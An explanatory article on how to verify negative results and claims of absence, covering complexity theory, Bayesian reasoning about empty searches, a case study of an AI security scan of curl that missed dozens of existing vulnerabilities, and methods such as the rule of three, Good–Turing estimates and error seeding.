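# Verifying negative results and claims of absence in research

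## Why is it harder to check that something is absent than that it is present?

A claim of absence is a statement that nothing of a given kind exists within a stated domain. Researchers often make such claims. A security reviewer reports that a program has no vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). An engineer concludes that a method cannot work. A doctoral student writes that no earlier paper did what the thesis does. Other people rely on these claims when they release the software, drop the method or accept the thesis. AI assistants now make such claims too when they search code or literature and find nothing.

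These are all claims that something does not exist, so a single example is enough to refute any of them. A working exploit refutes the reviewer, a successful run of the method refutes the engineer, and a paper with an earlier date refutes the student. An example that proves presence in this way is called a *witness*. No single observation can confirm the reviewer's claim, because each observation covers only one input or one stretch of code, while the claim covers all of them. Confirming it requires a proof, a check of every case, or a search good enough that it would very probably have found an exploit.

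Witnesses are not always easy to check. A reviewer can check an exploit by running it, but for the earlier paper, someone has to read both texts and decide whether they did the same thing.

### Scope

How hard it is to confirm a claim of absence depends mostly on the claim's scope: which code or literature it covers, under what conditions, and up to what date. Anyone can check that a desk drawer holds no passport by emptying it, but a program usually has too many possible inputs to check them all.

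In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test his university computer's multiplication instruction on every possible input. The computer multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible pairs. At 2^14 multiplications a second, the full test would take 2^40 seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, a remark programmers still quote. He repeated it in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), where he called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing absence and urged programmers to prove their programs correct instead.

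Faster hardware does not solve the problem. At ten billion multiplications a second, testing all of the old machine's pairs would take about three weeks. But a present-day processor multiplies 64-bit numbers, which makes 2^128 pairs, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 10^21 years.

Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally, and he knew it. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed elsewhere that testing every input in a finite set does prove the absence of bugs on that set. For example, a tester could run a calendar function on every date within 10,000 years of today, which is about 7.3 million dates. This would settle whether the function has bugs on those dates, provided the tester had an independent way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Limiting the claim to those dates makes it possible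 to check, but leaves the function's behavior on other dates untested.

Three similar statements about absence need different support. "I did not find the passport in the drawer" reports a search. "The passport is not in the drawer" is a claim about the drawer, which a careful enough search can establish. "A cello cannot be in the drawer" needs no search, because a cello is too big to fit. In software, the equivalents might be that a scanner reported nothing, that no input of up to four characters crashes version 2.1 of a program, and that no program in a certain language can write outside its own memory. A writer can turn one kind of statement into another by changing a few words, such as replacing "we found no flaws" with "there are no flaws" and leaving out the version number.

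### Short proofs of yes and long proofs of no

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, has an exact form of this asymmetry. One problem it studies is whether a logical formula, whose variables can each be true or false, has a setting of those variables that makes the whole formula true. A setting that works is called a witness, and checking it takes one pass through the formula. If no setting works, a list showing that every setting fails would prove it, but with 100 variables the list would have about 10^30 entries, too many for anyone to write down or read.

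NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes-answers have witnesses that are short and quick to check. "Short" means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. coNP contains the negations of these questions. For example, "Does some setting make this formula true?" is in NP, and its negation, "Does every setting make it false?", is in coNP.

Many claims of absence have short proofs. A formula that requires both A and not-A clearly can't be satisfied, and mathematicians can write short proofs that a very large number has no divisors except 1 and itself. Nobody knows whether every formula that is false under every setting of its variables has a short proof of this, which is equivalent to asking whether NP equals coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that the two are not equal. If they are right, then in any system of quickly checkable proofs, some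 of these formulas will have only extremely long proofs.

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that absence is harder to check than presence, which in complexity theory is the claim that NP and coNP differ. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), part of an online tracker of mathematical problems, still listed the topic as open on December 5. A proof would also settle the better-known problem of P versus NP, which asks whether every question with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. If it can, NP and coNP are the same, because a fast solver returns "no" as readily as "yes". Proving that NP and coNP differ would therefore prove that P and NP differ, and Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reported in late November that nobody had proved this since the question first arose in 1971.

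The exponential time hypothesis, itself a claim of absence, gives some reason for caution about relying on what most experts expect. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999 for formulas in which every clause joins three variables or their negations. They hypothesised that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for deciding such formulas needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published an algorithm that beats every bound of that form in late October 2026, and that Anthropic followed with its own paper. A simpler refutation, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), appeared within a month.

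The witness in this case was an algorithm, and the statement that it is fast enough on *every* formula is again a claim about all cases. Running it a few times would not have proved this, so OpenAI supplied a proof that the program Lean can check step by step.

A counterexample can refute a broad claim of absence without affecting a narrower one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the refutation's own parameters to calculate when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even the better of the algorithm's two versions searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The hypothesis covered inputs of all sizes, so it is false, but the algorithm does not affect a narrower claim about formulas that fit in a computer.

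Experts who expected an absence have also been right recently. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 24, 2026, less than four hours apart. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP means that no sequence of manageable length, using only additions and multiplications, computes the permanent, a quantity that differs from the determinant only in its plus and minus signs. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979. The result leaves P versus NP open.

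### What an empty search is worth

Most claims of absence in research rest on a search that found nothing, rather than on a proof or a complete check. The strength of this evidence depends on two probabilities. The *prior*, p, is the probability, before the search, that the thing is there. The *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that the search finds the thing if it is there.

If the thing is there, the search comes up empty with probability 1 − s. If it is not there, the search comes up empty for certain, assuming that someone checks each supposed find and throws out the false alarms. An empty result can therefore arise through a miss, with probability p(1 − s), or through real absence, with probability 1 − p. The probability that the thing is still there after an empty search is the first of these as a share of both:

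p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose reviewers apply a security review with a sensitivity of 0.9 to 1,000 programs, 500 of which have a serious flaw. The review catches 450 of the flawed programs, misses 50, and finds nothing in the 500 sound ones. So 550 programs get a clean report, and 50 of those, about 9%, are flawed. Suppose they then review 1,000 large old programs with the same sensitivity, but 980 of these have a serious flaw. The review misses 98 of them and again finds nothing in the 20 sound ones. Of the 118 clean reports, 98 are wrong, which is about 83%.

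| Sensitivity of the search | Still there, if p was 0.5 | Still there, if p was 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 33% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is the emptied drawer. In the top row nobody really looked, whatever the report may be called.

An empty search multiplies the odds that the thing is there by 1 − s, where s is the chance that the search would find it if it were there. A prior of 0.98 is odds of 49 to 1. One empty search with s = 0.9 lowers them to 4.9 to 1, and a second lowers them to 0.49 to 1, or a probability of about 33%. The second calculation holds only if the second search would catch 90% of what the first one missed. If two reviewers both skip the same difficult part of the code, the second empty search should lower the odds by less. Estimating s is a separate problem, and one method is to plant known flaws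 and count how many the search finds.

The rule also gives a fairer measure of testing than Dijkstra's "never". Suppose his multiplier had a fault that gave wrong answers for one pair in every thousand, scattered at random. One second of random testing covers 16,384 pairs, and the chance that all of them miss the fault is below one in ten million. Suppose instead that the fault affected only a single pair. A year of testing would cover about one pair in 35,000, so s would be around 0.00003 and a year of clean results would be almost no evidence that the fault was absent. Sensitivity depends on the kind of thing being searched for, so the same tests can be excellent for common faults and useless for rare ones. Dijkstra worried that whole classes of critical cases would go untested, and random sampling does little to prevent that when the classes are small.

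Unless the matter was already certain, an empty search is evidence of absence if and only if the search could have succeeded, that is, if s is above zero. The empty result is then more probable if the thing is absent than if it is present. By the law of likelihood, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Here the ratio is 1/(1 − s), which is 10 at a sensitivity of 0.9, about 1.05 at 0.05, and 1 at zero, where the result is no evidence either way. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is correct at zero sensitivity. For example, a fishing net with a ten-centimetre mesh brings up no small fish whether or not the lake holds any. Sensitivity is low but above zero when few animals fossilise and palaeontologists recover few of those fossils, so failing to find an intermediate form between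 two species counts only slightly against their having a common ancestor.

Evidence that something is absent can still leave it likely to be present. In the example of the old programs, a clean report was fairly strong evidence that a program had no flaw, with a ratio of 10, but five out of six programs that received one still had a flaw.

Logicians call a related mistake the argument from ignorance, as when someone concludes that a program is sound because nobody has shown that it is flawed. The inference is bad because it leaves out how likely a search was to find a flaw and how common flaws are in such programs. Perhaps nobody looked, or the search would have missed that kind of flaw, or flaws are so common that one clean search changes little. With both probabilities included, the same form of reasoning can be reasonable. If a trial would very probably have revealed a drug's harmful effect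 and did not, a doctor has good reason to think the drug safer than before.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer describes the usual probabilistic view as holding that missing evidence counts when researchers strongly expected to find it. Brewer objects that researchers who study the deep past work with poor records and rarely have such an expectation, yet they appeal to missing evidence anyway. Brewer argues instead that the appeal is warranted on pragmatic grounds, because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around their main one.

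The objection works against a version of the view that has a threshold, but the rule above has none. With a prior of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.05, an empty search lowers the probability that the thing is present to 48.7%, a real but tiny shift. The arithmetic doesn't explain why a geologist would base further work on so small a shift. Brewer's account seems useful there, but the reason it gives is a reason to keep investigating. A geologist can have good grounds for pursuing the hypothesis that something never existed while still putting the odds close to even.

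## What was a nearly empty security audit of curl worth?

curl is a free program for transferring files over the internet. Phones, cars and game consoles run it too, mostly through its library version, libcurl. In May 2026 an AI model searched curl's source code for vulnerabilities and found almost none. Other searchers spent the next six months finding ones it had missed. The curl project publishes the first affected version for each vulnerability, so anyone can check which of these were already in the code in May.

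The model was Claude Mythos. Anthropic had announced it in April and at first gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), says he signed up for access but never got it, so he accepted an offer to have someone else run the scan and send him the report. It arrived on May 6 and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent some hours reviewing them and accepted one, with severity Low. The team called three others false positives, because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings, and the last one an ordinary bug. The report described about twenty bugs in all.

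### What the scan covered

Stenberg published the full report under his GitHub username, bagder, as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (2026), and linked to it from his blog in July. The scope was all of curl's library and command-line tool at one fixed version, about 178,000 lines of C. The *coverage*, the part of the scope that a search examines, was smaller. Mythos read about 64,000 of those lines (36%) one by one and searched the rest of the library for suspicious patterns.

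Mythos worked in three phases. It first read about 55 source files looking for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. C does little to prevent these errors, and attackers can sometimes use them to take over a machine. Mythos then sorted curl's 188 earlier CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) into eight kinds of mistake and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code. Finally, it extended the search with experiments, such as presenting seven odd certificates to copies of curl that used five different encryption libraries.

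A suspected flaw counted as a finding only if it met five conditions. For example, the dangerous value had to come from a network, a file or a user, and no earlier check in the code could block it. The plan also called for recording every area where the search found nothing, so that a restarted scan would not repeat the work. The report is so useful now because, as a result, it gives a verdict on several dozen areas, nearly all of them "clean".

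Before the results, the report's plan stated an expectation that the scan was unlikely to find anything in the "hot paths", which included HTTP/1, TLS encryption and the core URL-parsing code, because so many people and tools had already checked them. The plan directed effort to eight other targets, such as recent changes and rarely used protocols. Mythos later read the main HTTP files and the certificate checks, and marked them clean. Stenberg quoted the expectation in his post and added that the scan "correctly found no problems in those areas". Finding nothing doesn't justify the word "correctly", because a search can miss problems, especially where the searcher expects to find none.

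Stenberg's post similarly quoted "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" without mentioning that, in the full report, this was the result of the first phase only. The third phase did produce a memory-safety finding. Several threads could change a shared cache at once, so two of them might free the same piece of memory.

The report's summary attributed the nearly empty result to curl's defences and its long history of audits, which would mean there was little to find. Stenberg's main conclusion was that the hype around the model, Mythos, was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the AI tools curl already used, although he thought all of these tools far better than older code analyzers. He did not conclude that curl was free of flaws. More reports came in while he was drafting the post, and he hoped to repeat such scans until the tools "truly stop finding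 new problems".

Others were more cautious about judging the model. A reply post, also titled *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, objected that nobody knew what method the unnamed operator had used or how well that person knew curl. Security Affairs, in *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*, concluded that the result neither confirmed the hype nor discredited the technology.

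### What later searches found

Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of June 12, 2026, that the project had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. He also wrote that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. This work produced 22 issues, and the project confirmed one as a vulnerability. Release 8.21.0 fixed 18 vulnerabilities in late June, a record for the project.

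In August, AI searches of curl found nothing new. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes an August 24 post in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE, which sells a competing AI scanner, then ran its scanner on curl and sent in 29 reports. Within days, curl's maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of severity Low. Fort works for AISLE and has a commercial interest in telling this story, but Stenberg had posted the empty result beforehand, and the maintainers decided which reports counted.

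Release 8.22.0 followed on September 2 with nine security fixes. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) then announced 22 more fixes for release 8.23.0 in October, including one for a vulnerability rated HIGH severity.

| Release | Vulnerabilities | Already in the code in May | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.21.0 (June) | 18 | 18 | at least 3 |
| 8.22.0 (September) | 9 | at least 4 | at least 2 |
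| 8.23.0 (October) | 22 | at least 16 | at least 3 |

The 18 flaws fixed in June's release, 8.21.0, include the one Mythos found. Each must have been in an earlier release, and the latest of those came out in April, before the scan. For the other two releases, the count comes from curl's vulnerability data, its list of flaws in version 8.19.0 and the advisory *CVE-2026-18924*. At least 20 of the 31 flaws were therefore in versions older than the scan. One of them, which let a proxy server trick curl into handing over a user's password for another site, had been there since version 7.10.8.

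Judging by their descriptions, 17 of the 20 flaws were also in areas that Mythos's report listed as covered, including FTP, TFTP, IMAP, cookies and HTTP/2. The other three involve the cleanup of multipart form data, a check of SSH server keys, and a function that gives an application the address it ended up at. This comparison is rough, because an area could be on the list even if nobody had read the faulty line closely.

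Two of the 17 flaws were in TLS, one of the hot paths. Both let a server bypass key pinning, a setting that makes an application accept only one particular server key. Pinning is optional, so it's debatable whether it belongs to a hot path, but both flaws had been in curl for more than forty releases.

The HIGH flaw, CVE-2026-92392, is a use-after-free, meaning that curl uses a piece of memory after it has been freed. Stenberg's follow-up post, *A UAF turned RCE*, explains how an attack would work. A malicious server lets curl begin an upload over HTTP/2, stalls it and then cancels it. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to the transfer's record, which the application then frees. While libcurl is shutting down, it downloads more data from the server, and this data lands in the memory that held the record. curl still treats that memory as the record and reads from it the address of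 a function to run, but the server's data has replaced that address.

Stenberg considers a crash much more likely than a takeover, which requires, among other things, an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a specific memory layout that differs from one system to the next. Even so, the flaw is only the third that curl has published with severity HIGH since 2021. It affects versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so it was in the code when Mythos scanned it in May and when Mythos and Codex Security found nothing in August.

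Luna Tong of Anthropic reported this flaw on September 15 using the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects. The curl project itself enrolled in late October. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived on November 5. The maintainers confirmed five, all with Low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was plainly wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

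### Why the scan missed them

In some places Mythos was looking for a different kind of mistake from the one later found. It read the code for TFTP, an old and simple file-transfer protocol, checked that no message from a server could overflow a buffer, and marked the file clean. AISLE later reported a flaw there that doesn't involve an overflow. When curl asks to download a file, a malicious server can answer as if curl had asked to upload one, and curl then sends data from the application. "Clean" may have been correct for memory errors, but the list of covered areas did not include that limit.

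In other places Mythos checked the relevant code for the right problem but wrongly judged it safe. curl keeps connections open so that later transfers can use them, and it must not reuse a connection if the security settings have changed. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in this check. When curl compared the settings, it left out some of those for client certificates, in particular those for the private key. The list of affected versions in sec-certs' *CVE-2026-8932* (2026) starts with curl 7.7, which came out in 2001. Mythos had considered the private-key settings in May. Its log records them as safe because they are tied to the client certificate, which curl did compare.

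According to the same line of the log, curl also compared all seven settings in another group. One of these makes curl trust the operating system's certificate store. In August AISLE reported that curl would reuse a connection even when this setting had changed, and the flaw dated from version 7.71.0.

The HTTP/2 flaw may be another example. According to the May log, curl clears its pointers to a transfer's record before freeing the record, which is the right thing to check for a use-after-free. Stenberg does not say in his account which pointer curl kept, so Mythos may have checked a different one.

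Reading more lines would not have helped with the connection settings, since Mythos had already examined them. A second and independent judgement might have.

### Other readings of the later finds

Most of the later flaws were minor. curl rated 14 of June's 18 flaws Low, and Stenberg complains that AI tools now find strange combinations of options that no real application would use. Other organisations sometimes rate the same flaws very differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives one of June's flaws 9.8 out of 10, which is critical. curl rates it Low, and its own advisory, also titled *CVE-2026-10536*, explains that only applications using an extremely rare and outdated HTTP/2 option can trigger it. curl's rating seems better founded because it reflects who could actually be affected. If the claim is only that nothing serious remained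 in curl in May, most of the later flaws are irrelevant to it, but the one rated High still refutes it.

Far more people were searching after May than before. AISLE, which found six of June's 18 vulnerabilities, credits Stenberg's own post with setting off a wave of research on curl. It is unfair to judge Mythos by comparing its one find with the later total, because many searchers produced that total over half a year. However, the flaws they found were already in the code.

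According to the version data, at least 38 of the 49 vulnerabilities in the table were already in the code when it was scanned. The scan could not have caught flaws introduced later, and the next two releases included over a thousand commits.

The tools also changed. Anthropic's scanner found the high-severity flaw four months after Mythos missed it, but Stenberg does not think the company discloses which model the scanner uses. The improvement could have come from a newer model, better instructions or more computing time.

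The project has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Stenberg describes this as a gradual change that mostly affects the least serious reports. In November the maintainers classed 80% of the OSS Scanner's reports as ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for reports earlier in the year. Stricter classification makes later counts smaller, so it cannot explain why the counts rose after May, but it makes the five confirmed reports in November hard to compare with the 18 in June.

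By late November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. About 18 came before the scan and about 63 after it, judging by the numbering in curl's CVE table. Stenberg attributes 14 of the 81 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Mythos's line-by-line reading of the files therefore targeted a type of flaw that accounts for a minority of curl's vulnerabilities.

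### How sensitive was the scan?

The code that Mythos searched contained at least 38 vulnerabilities that are now known, and Mythos found one of them. That suggests a sensitivity of less than 3%. Any undiscovered flaws would lower the figure further.

The scan's sensitivity to memory errors can be estimated separately. At least seven of the memory errors in the table were in the code in May, and Mythos found none of them. With a 50% chance of catching each one, it would have missed all seven less than 1% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would have missed all seven about half the time. So the scan was probably not good at finding the memory errors left in curl, but seven misses are too few to show whether its sensitivity was 10% or close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the misses were independent, but three of the seven errors were in the HTTP/2 code, where a single misunderstanding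 could have caused Mythos to miss all three.

The report's explanation, that there was little to find, was therefore wrong. It was never very likely, because curl had 188 published CVEs by May and was still receiving reports. More flaws almost certainly remained, and by the updating rule even a very good search would have left that probability high. The scan found one vulnerability and about twenty bugs, but it provided almost no evidence that curl was secure.

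The 3% is not a general figure for AI audits, or even for Mythos, because the easier flaws in curl were already gone. Other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred fixes in the eight to ten months before the scan. Stenberg made this point in May, and he expected such a scan to find many problems in any project that had never had one. The same model with the same instructions could have a much higher sensitivity on such a project.

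Nobody planted known flaws in curl before the scan to see how many Mythos would find, and nobody has published a repeat of the scan under the same conditions. The report identifies the exact version of the code, so someone with access to Mythos could still scan that version again, with more time or different instructions, and count how many of the 38 the model finds. It would have to work without internet access, because the answers are now public.

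## How can one estimate what a search has missed?

Other searchers took six months to show how much the May scan of curl had missed. Someone deciding whether to release a program needs an estimate sooner, and four methods can provide one. They use the number of clean tests, the behaviours that turned up only once, flaws planted in advance, or the overlap between several searches. Each depends on an assumption about how the search works, and when that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be off by a factor of more than a thousand.

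### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a program on 3,000 random inputs and it handles all of them correctly. If the program failed on 1% of inputs, the probability of this result would be below one in a trillion. If it failed on one in 10,000, the probability would be about 74%. So the test rules out the first failure rate but not the second. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures, by the usual 5% standard.

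If each input independently has probability p of causing a failure, then n inputs in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which this equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n inputs are tested and none fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 inputs, that is 1 in 1,000. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small: for ten inputs it gives 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%. For a 99% limit, the 3 becomes 4.6.

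The result means that if the failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% probability, which would also depend on the prior. The bound also falls slowly, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million inputs without a failure.

The derivation multiplies probabilities, so it assumes the trials are independent. If the tester ran 300 different inputs ten times each, and the program always treats the same input the same way, the 3,000 runs count as only 300 trials and the bound is 1 in 100.

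This mistake is easier to make with AI reviewers, because their answers change from run to run, which makes each rerun look like an independent trial. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results across three runs. Reruns do help, but less than independent trials would. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran 50 models ten times each on 50 known vulnerabilities, chosen because models catch them only some of the time. The results varied more than independent trials with a fixed success rate would. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether cheaper models can rediscover known flaws, also found that repeated passes were correlated.

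Suppose a model finds half of all flaws in a single run. If it has a 50% chance of catching each flaw every time, ten runs miss about one flaw in 1,000. If it always catches the same half, ten runs still miss 50%. Real models are somewhere in between.

In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical AI scans of Pillow, an image library for Python, reported between 125 and 147 findings each. Together they reported 243 different places in the code, only 56 of which appeared in all ten runs. The second run added 32 findings on average, and the third added 18. But every run started from the same list of 30,594 suspicious-looking places, and the model only decided which were real problems, so repeating the scan could not reveal a flaw that was missing from the list.

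### Things seen only once

The rule of three uses only the number of clean tests. A second method also uses how often the tests did something new. It is common in fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs.

The method began as a way of estimating the probability of seeing something new. Suppose an ecologist catches 1,000 beetles in a forest, and 30 of them belong to species caught only once. If the ecologist sets aside one of the 1,000 at random, the chance that its species is missing from the other 999 is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The next beetle caught would be just as random, so 3% is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that it belongs to a new species. In general, the estimate is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the number of individuals caught.

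*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) traces the formula, now known as the Good–Turing estimate, to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) mentions that Good credited it to Alan Turing. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because a sample of 999 beetles misses slightly more than a sample of 1,000. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore call it a conservative upper bound, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In their simulations of a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 samples, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time.

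Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied methods for estimating unseen species to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and what the program does with the input (for example, which path it takes through the code) corresponds to the species. Böhme was answering Hamlet and Taylor's older argument that a fuzzer that has found nothing justifies no confidence that a program is free of vulnerabilities, however long it has run. He hypothesised that the rare behaviours already observed carry information about those not yet observed. He tested this by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months of running time, and the estimates were reasonably accurate.

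*Residual risk* is the probability that the next test input triggers a bug when testing has found none so far. Fuzzing researchers estimate it by applying Good–Turing to pieces of code, because counting bugs would always give an estimate of zero. If 12 pieces of code have run exactly once in 10,000 inputs, the estimated probability that the next input runs new code is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This probability should be at least as high as the residual risk, on the reasoning that an input that triggers a bug also runs new code.

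That reasoning overlooks bugs in code that has already run many times but that appear only for certain values, as when a program divides by a number that is almost never zero. Triggering such a bug requires no new code, so a count of new code does not register it. The rule of three does cover these bugs. It also gives a lower ceiling on residual risk than Good–Turing whenever more than three pieces of code have run exactly once, provided the inputs come independently from a fixed random generator. Good–Turing, however, shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program, which helps a tester decide when to stop.

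#### Code that runs together

Unlike a beetle, which belongs to only one species, a single program input can run thousands of pieces of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show why this is a problem using an imaginary program. After 99 inputs, four pieces of code have run exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 4/99, or 0.04. The 100th input enters a rarely used branch and runs about a thousand new pieces. Now 1,021 pieces have run exactly once and the estimate jumps to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

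Their solution is to count inputs instead of pieces of code. They count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code no other input ran, and divide by the total number of inputs. The 100th input then adds one to the count, however many new pieces it ran, and the estimate only rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

Lee and Böhme compared the two estimates on eight programs, fuzzing each in 20 separate 24-hour runs. To approximate the true probability at a given point, they ran as many further inputs as they had run so far and counted how many reached new code. After a day of fuzzing the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code had run exactly once, but they came from only 59 inputs. In the next batch of equal size, 58 inputs reached new code. Good–Turing was therefore about seven times too high, and the new estimate was almost exactly right.

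| Program | Average error of Good–Turing | Average error of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 850% | 14% |
| FreeType | 385% | 20% |
| libxml2 | 71% | 11% |
| libpcap | 1,587% | 471% |
| libpng | 162% | 110% |

The errors in the table are percentages of the true probability. Across all eight programs, the new method's error was typically about one-fifth of Good–Turing's. The gain was small for libpng, where code that runs once is rarely part of a long chain, but it made a large practical difference for SQLite. A tester who wanted to stop once fewer than one input in 1,000 reached new SQLite code should have stopped after about six minutes. Using the new method, they would have stopped after seven minutes, and using Good–Turing, after almost six hours.

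Both methods are much worse at estimating residual risk itself, because most new code contains no bug. On four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day, the average error was 39 to 348 times the true risk for the new method and 124 to 3,557 times for Good–Turing.

#### Fuzzers that adapt

All these results come from fuzzers that generate every input in the same way, but most fuzzers used in practice adapt as they run. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further inputs by changing it slightly. This is like an ecologist moving camp to wherever a new species has just turned up. The earlier catches come from places where the ecologist no longer looks, and the chance of finding something new jumps after each move. Good–Turing averages over the whole history, so it underestimates that chance.

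In 2018 experiments with AFL, an adaptive fuzzer, Böhme found that the bias was modest and shrank as the fuzzer ran longer. Lee and Böhme report much larger errors for two later methods designed for adaptive fuzzers. One uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last kept a new input. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. The other combines separate estimates for each input the fuzzer has kept. Its estimates were too high by a factor of about 70, which Lee and Böhme's correction reduced to about 33.

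For adaptive fuzzers, the second of these methods is safer, although neither is accurate. Overestimating the risk wastes computing time, but a tester who relies on an estimate that is 2,600 times too low may declare a program safe while the fuzzer is still regularly finding new behaviour.

### Planted flaws

*Error seeding* measures a search directly. Before a review, someone plants known flaws in the code without telling the reviewer where they are. Suppose the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, along with six natural ones that nobody knew about. The reviewer's sensitivity to the planted flaws was 15/20, or 75%. If it was the same for natural flaws, the six are 75% of the total:

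6 / 0.75 = 8

So about two natural flaws remain unfound. This estimate is rough because a reviewer who finds 15 of 20 flaws might have a true sensitivity of about 51% to 91%. That range alone puts the total number of natural flaws between seven and twelve, and the role of chance in finding six of them widens the range further.

If the reviewer finds no natural flaws, the formula gives an estimate of zero, even if they found only one of twenty planted flaws. The measured sensitivity can still go into the rule for updating on an empty search. With a sensitivity of 75%, an empty search divides the odds by four, so a 50% probability that the code contains a given flaw falls to 20%.

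A planted flaw is a *positive control*, a known case included in a search or experiment to show that the method can detect what it is meant to detect. For example, a laboratory testing blood samples for a virus also tests a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, something is wrong with the test and the other negative results cannot be trusted.

A single control can expose a broken search, but it provides little information about how much a working search misses. If a reviewer finds all 20 planted flaws, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/20, or 15%, on the miss rate at the 95% confidence level. If only one flaw was planted and the reviewer finds it, the exact equation gives an upper limit of 95%.

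#### Are planted flaws realistic?

The method assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, but they are often easier. An engineer in a hurry might plant a flaw by deleting a length check, a textbook mistake that every reviewer looks for. The natural flaws in an old program are those that earlier reviewers and tools missed. If a reviewer finds 75% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the natural ones, six natural finds imply 20 natural flaws in all, so 14 remain. The method would estimate that only two remain, because it applies the 75% rate to both kinds.

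Artificial flaws can also be harder than real ones. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a test in which AI models tried to repair 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones. The models had more trouble with the artificial ones, and there was much less overlap in which of these different models fixed. Finding flaws may be different from repairing them, but the result is a reason not to assume that the bias always goes in one direction.

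The number of planted flaws per file matters too. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), language models had to list all the vulnerabilities in a file. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of vulnerabilities when a C file contained one, but only 39% when it contained nine. The study describes this as giving up after a few finds. Newer models may be less prone to this, but someone who plants 20 flaws in one file to get a precise measurement could still underestimate the reviewer. Spreading the flaws over many files avoids the problem.

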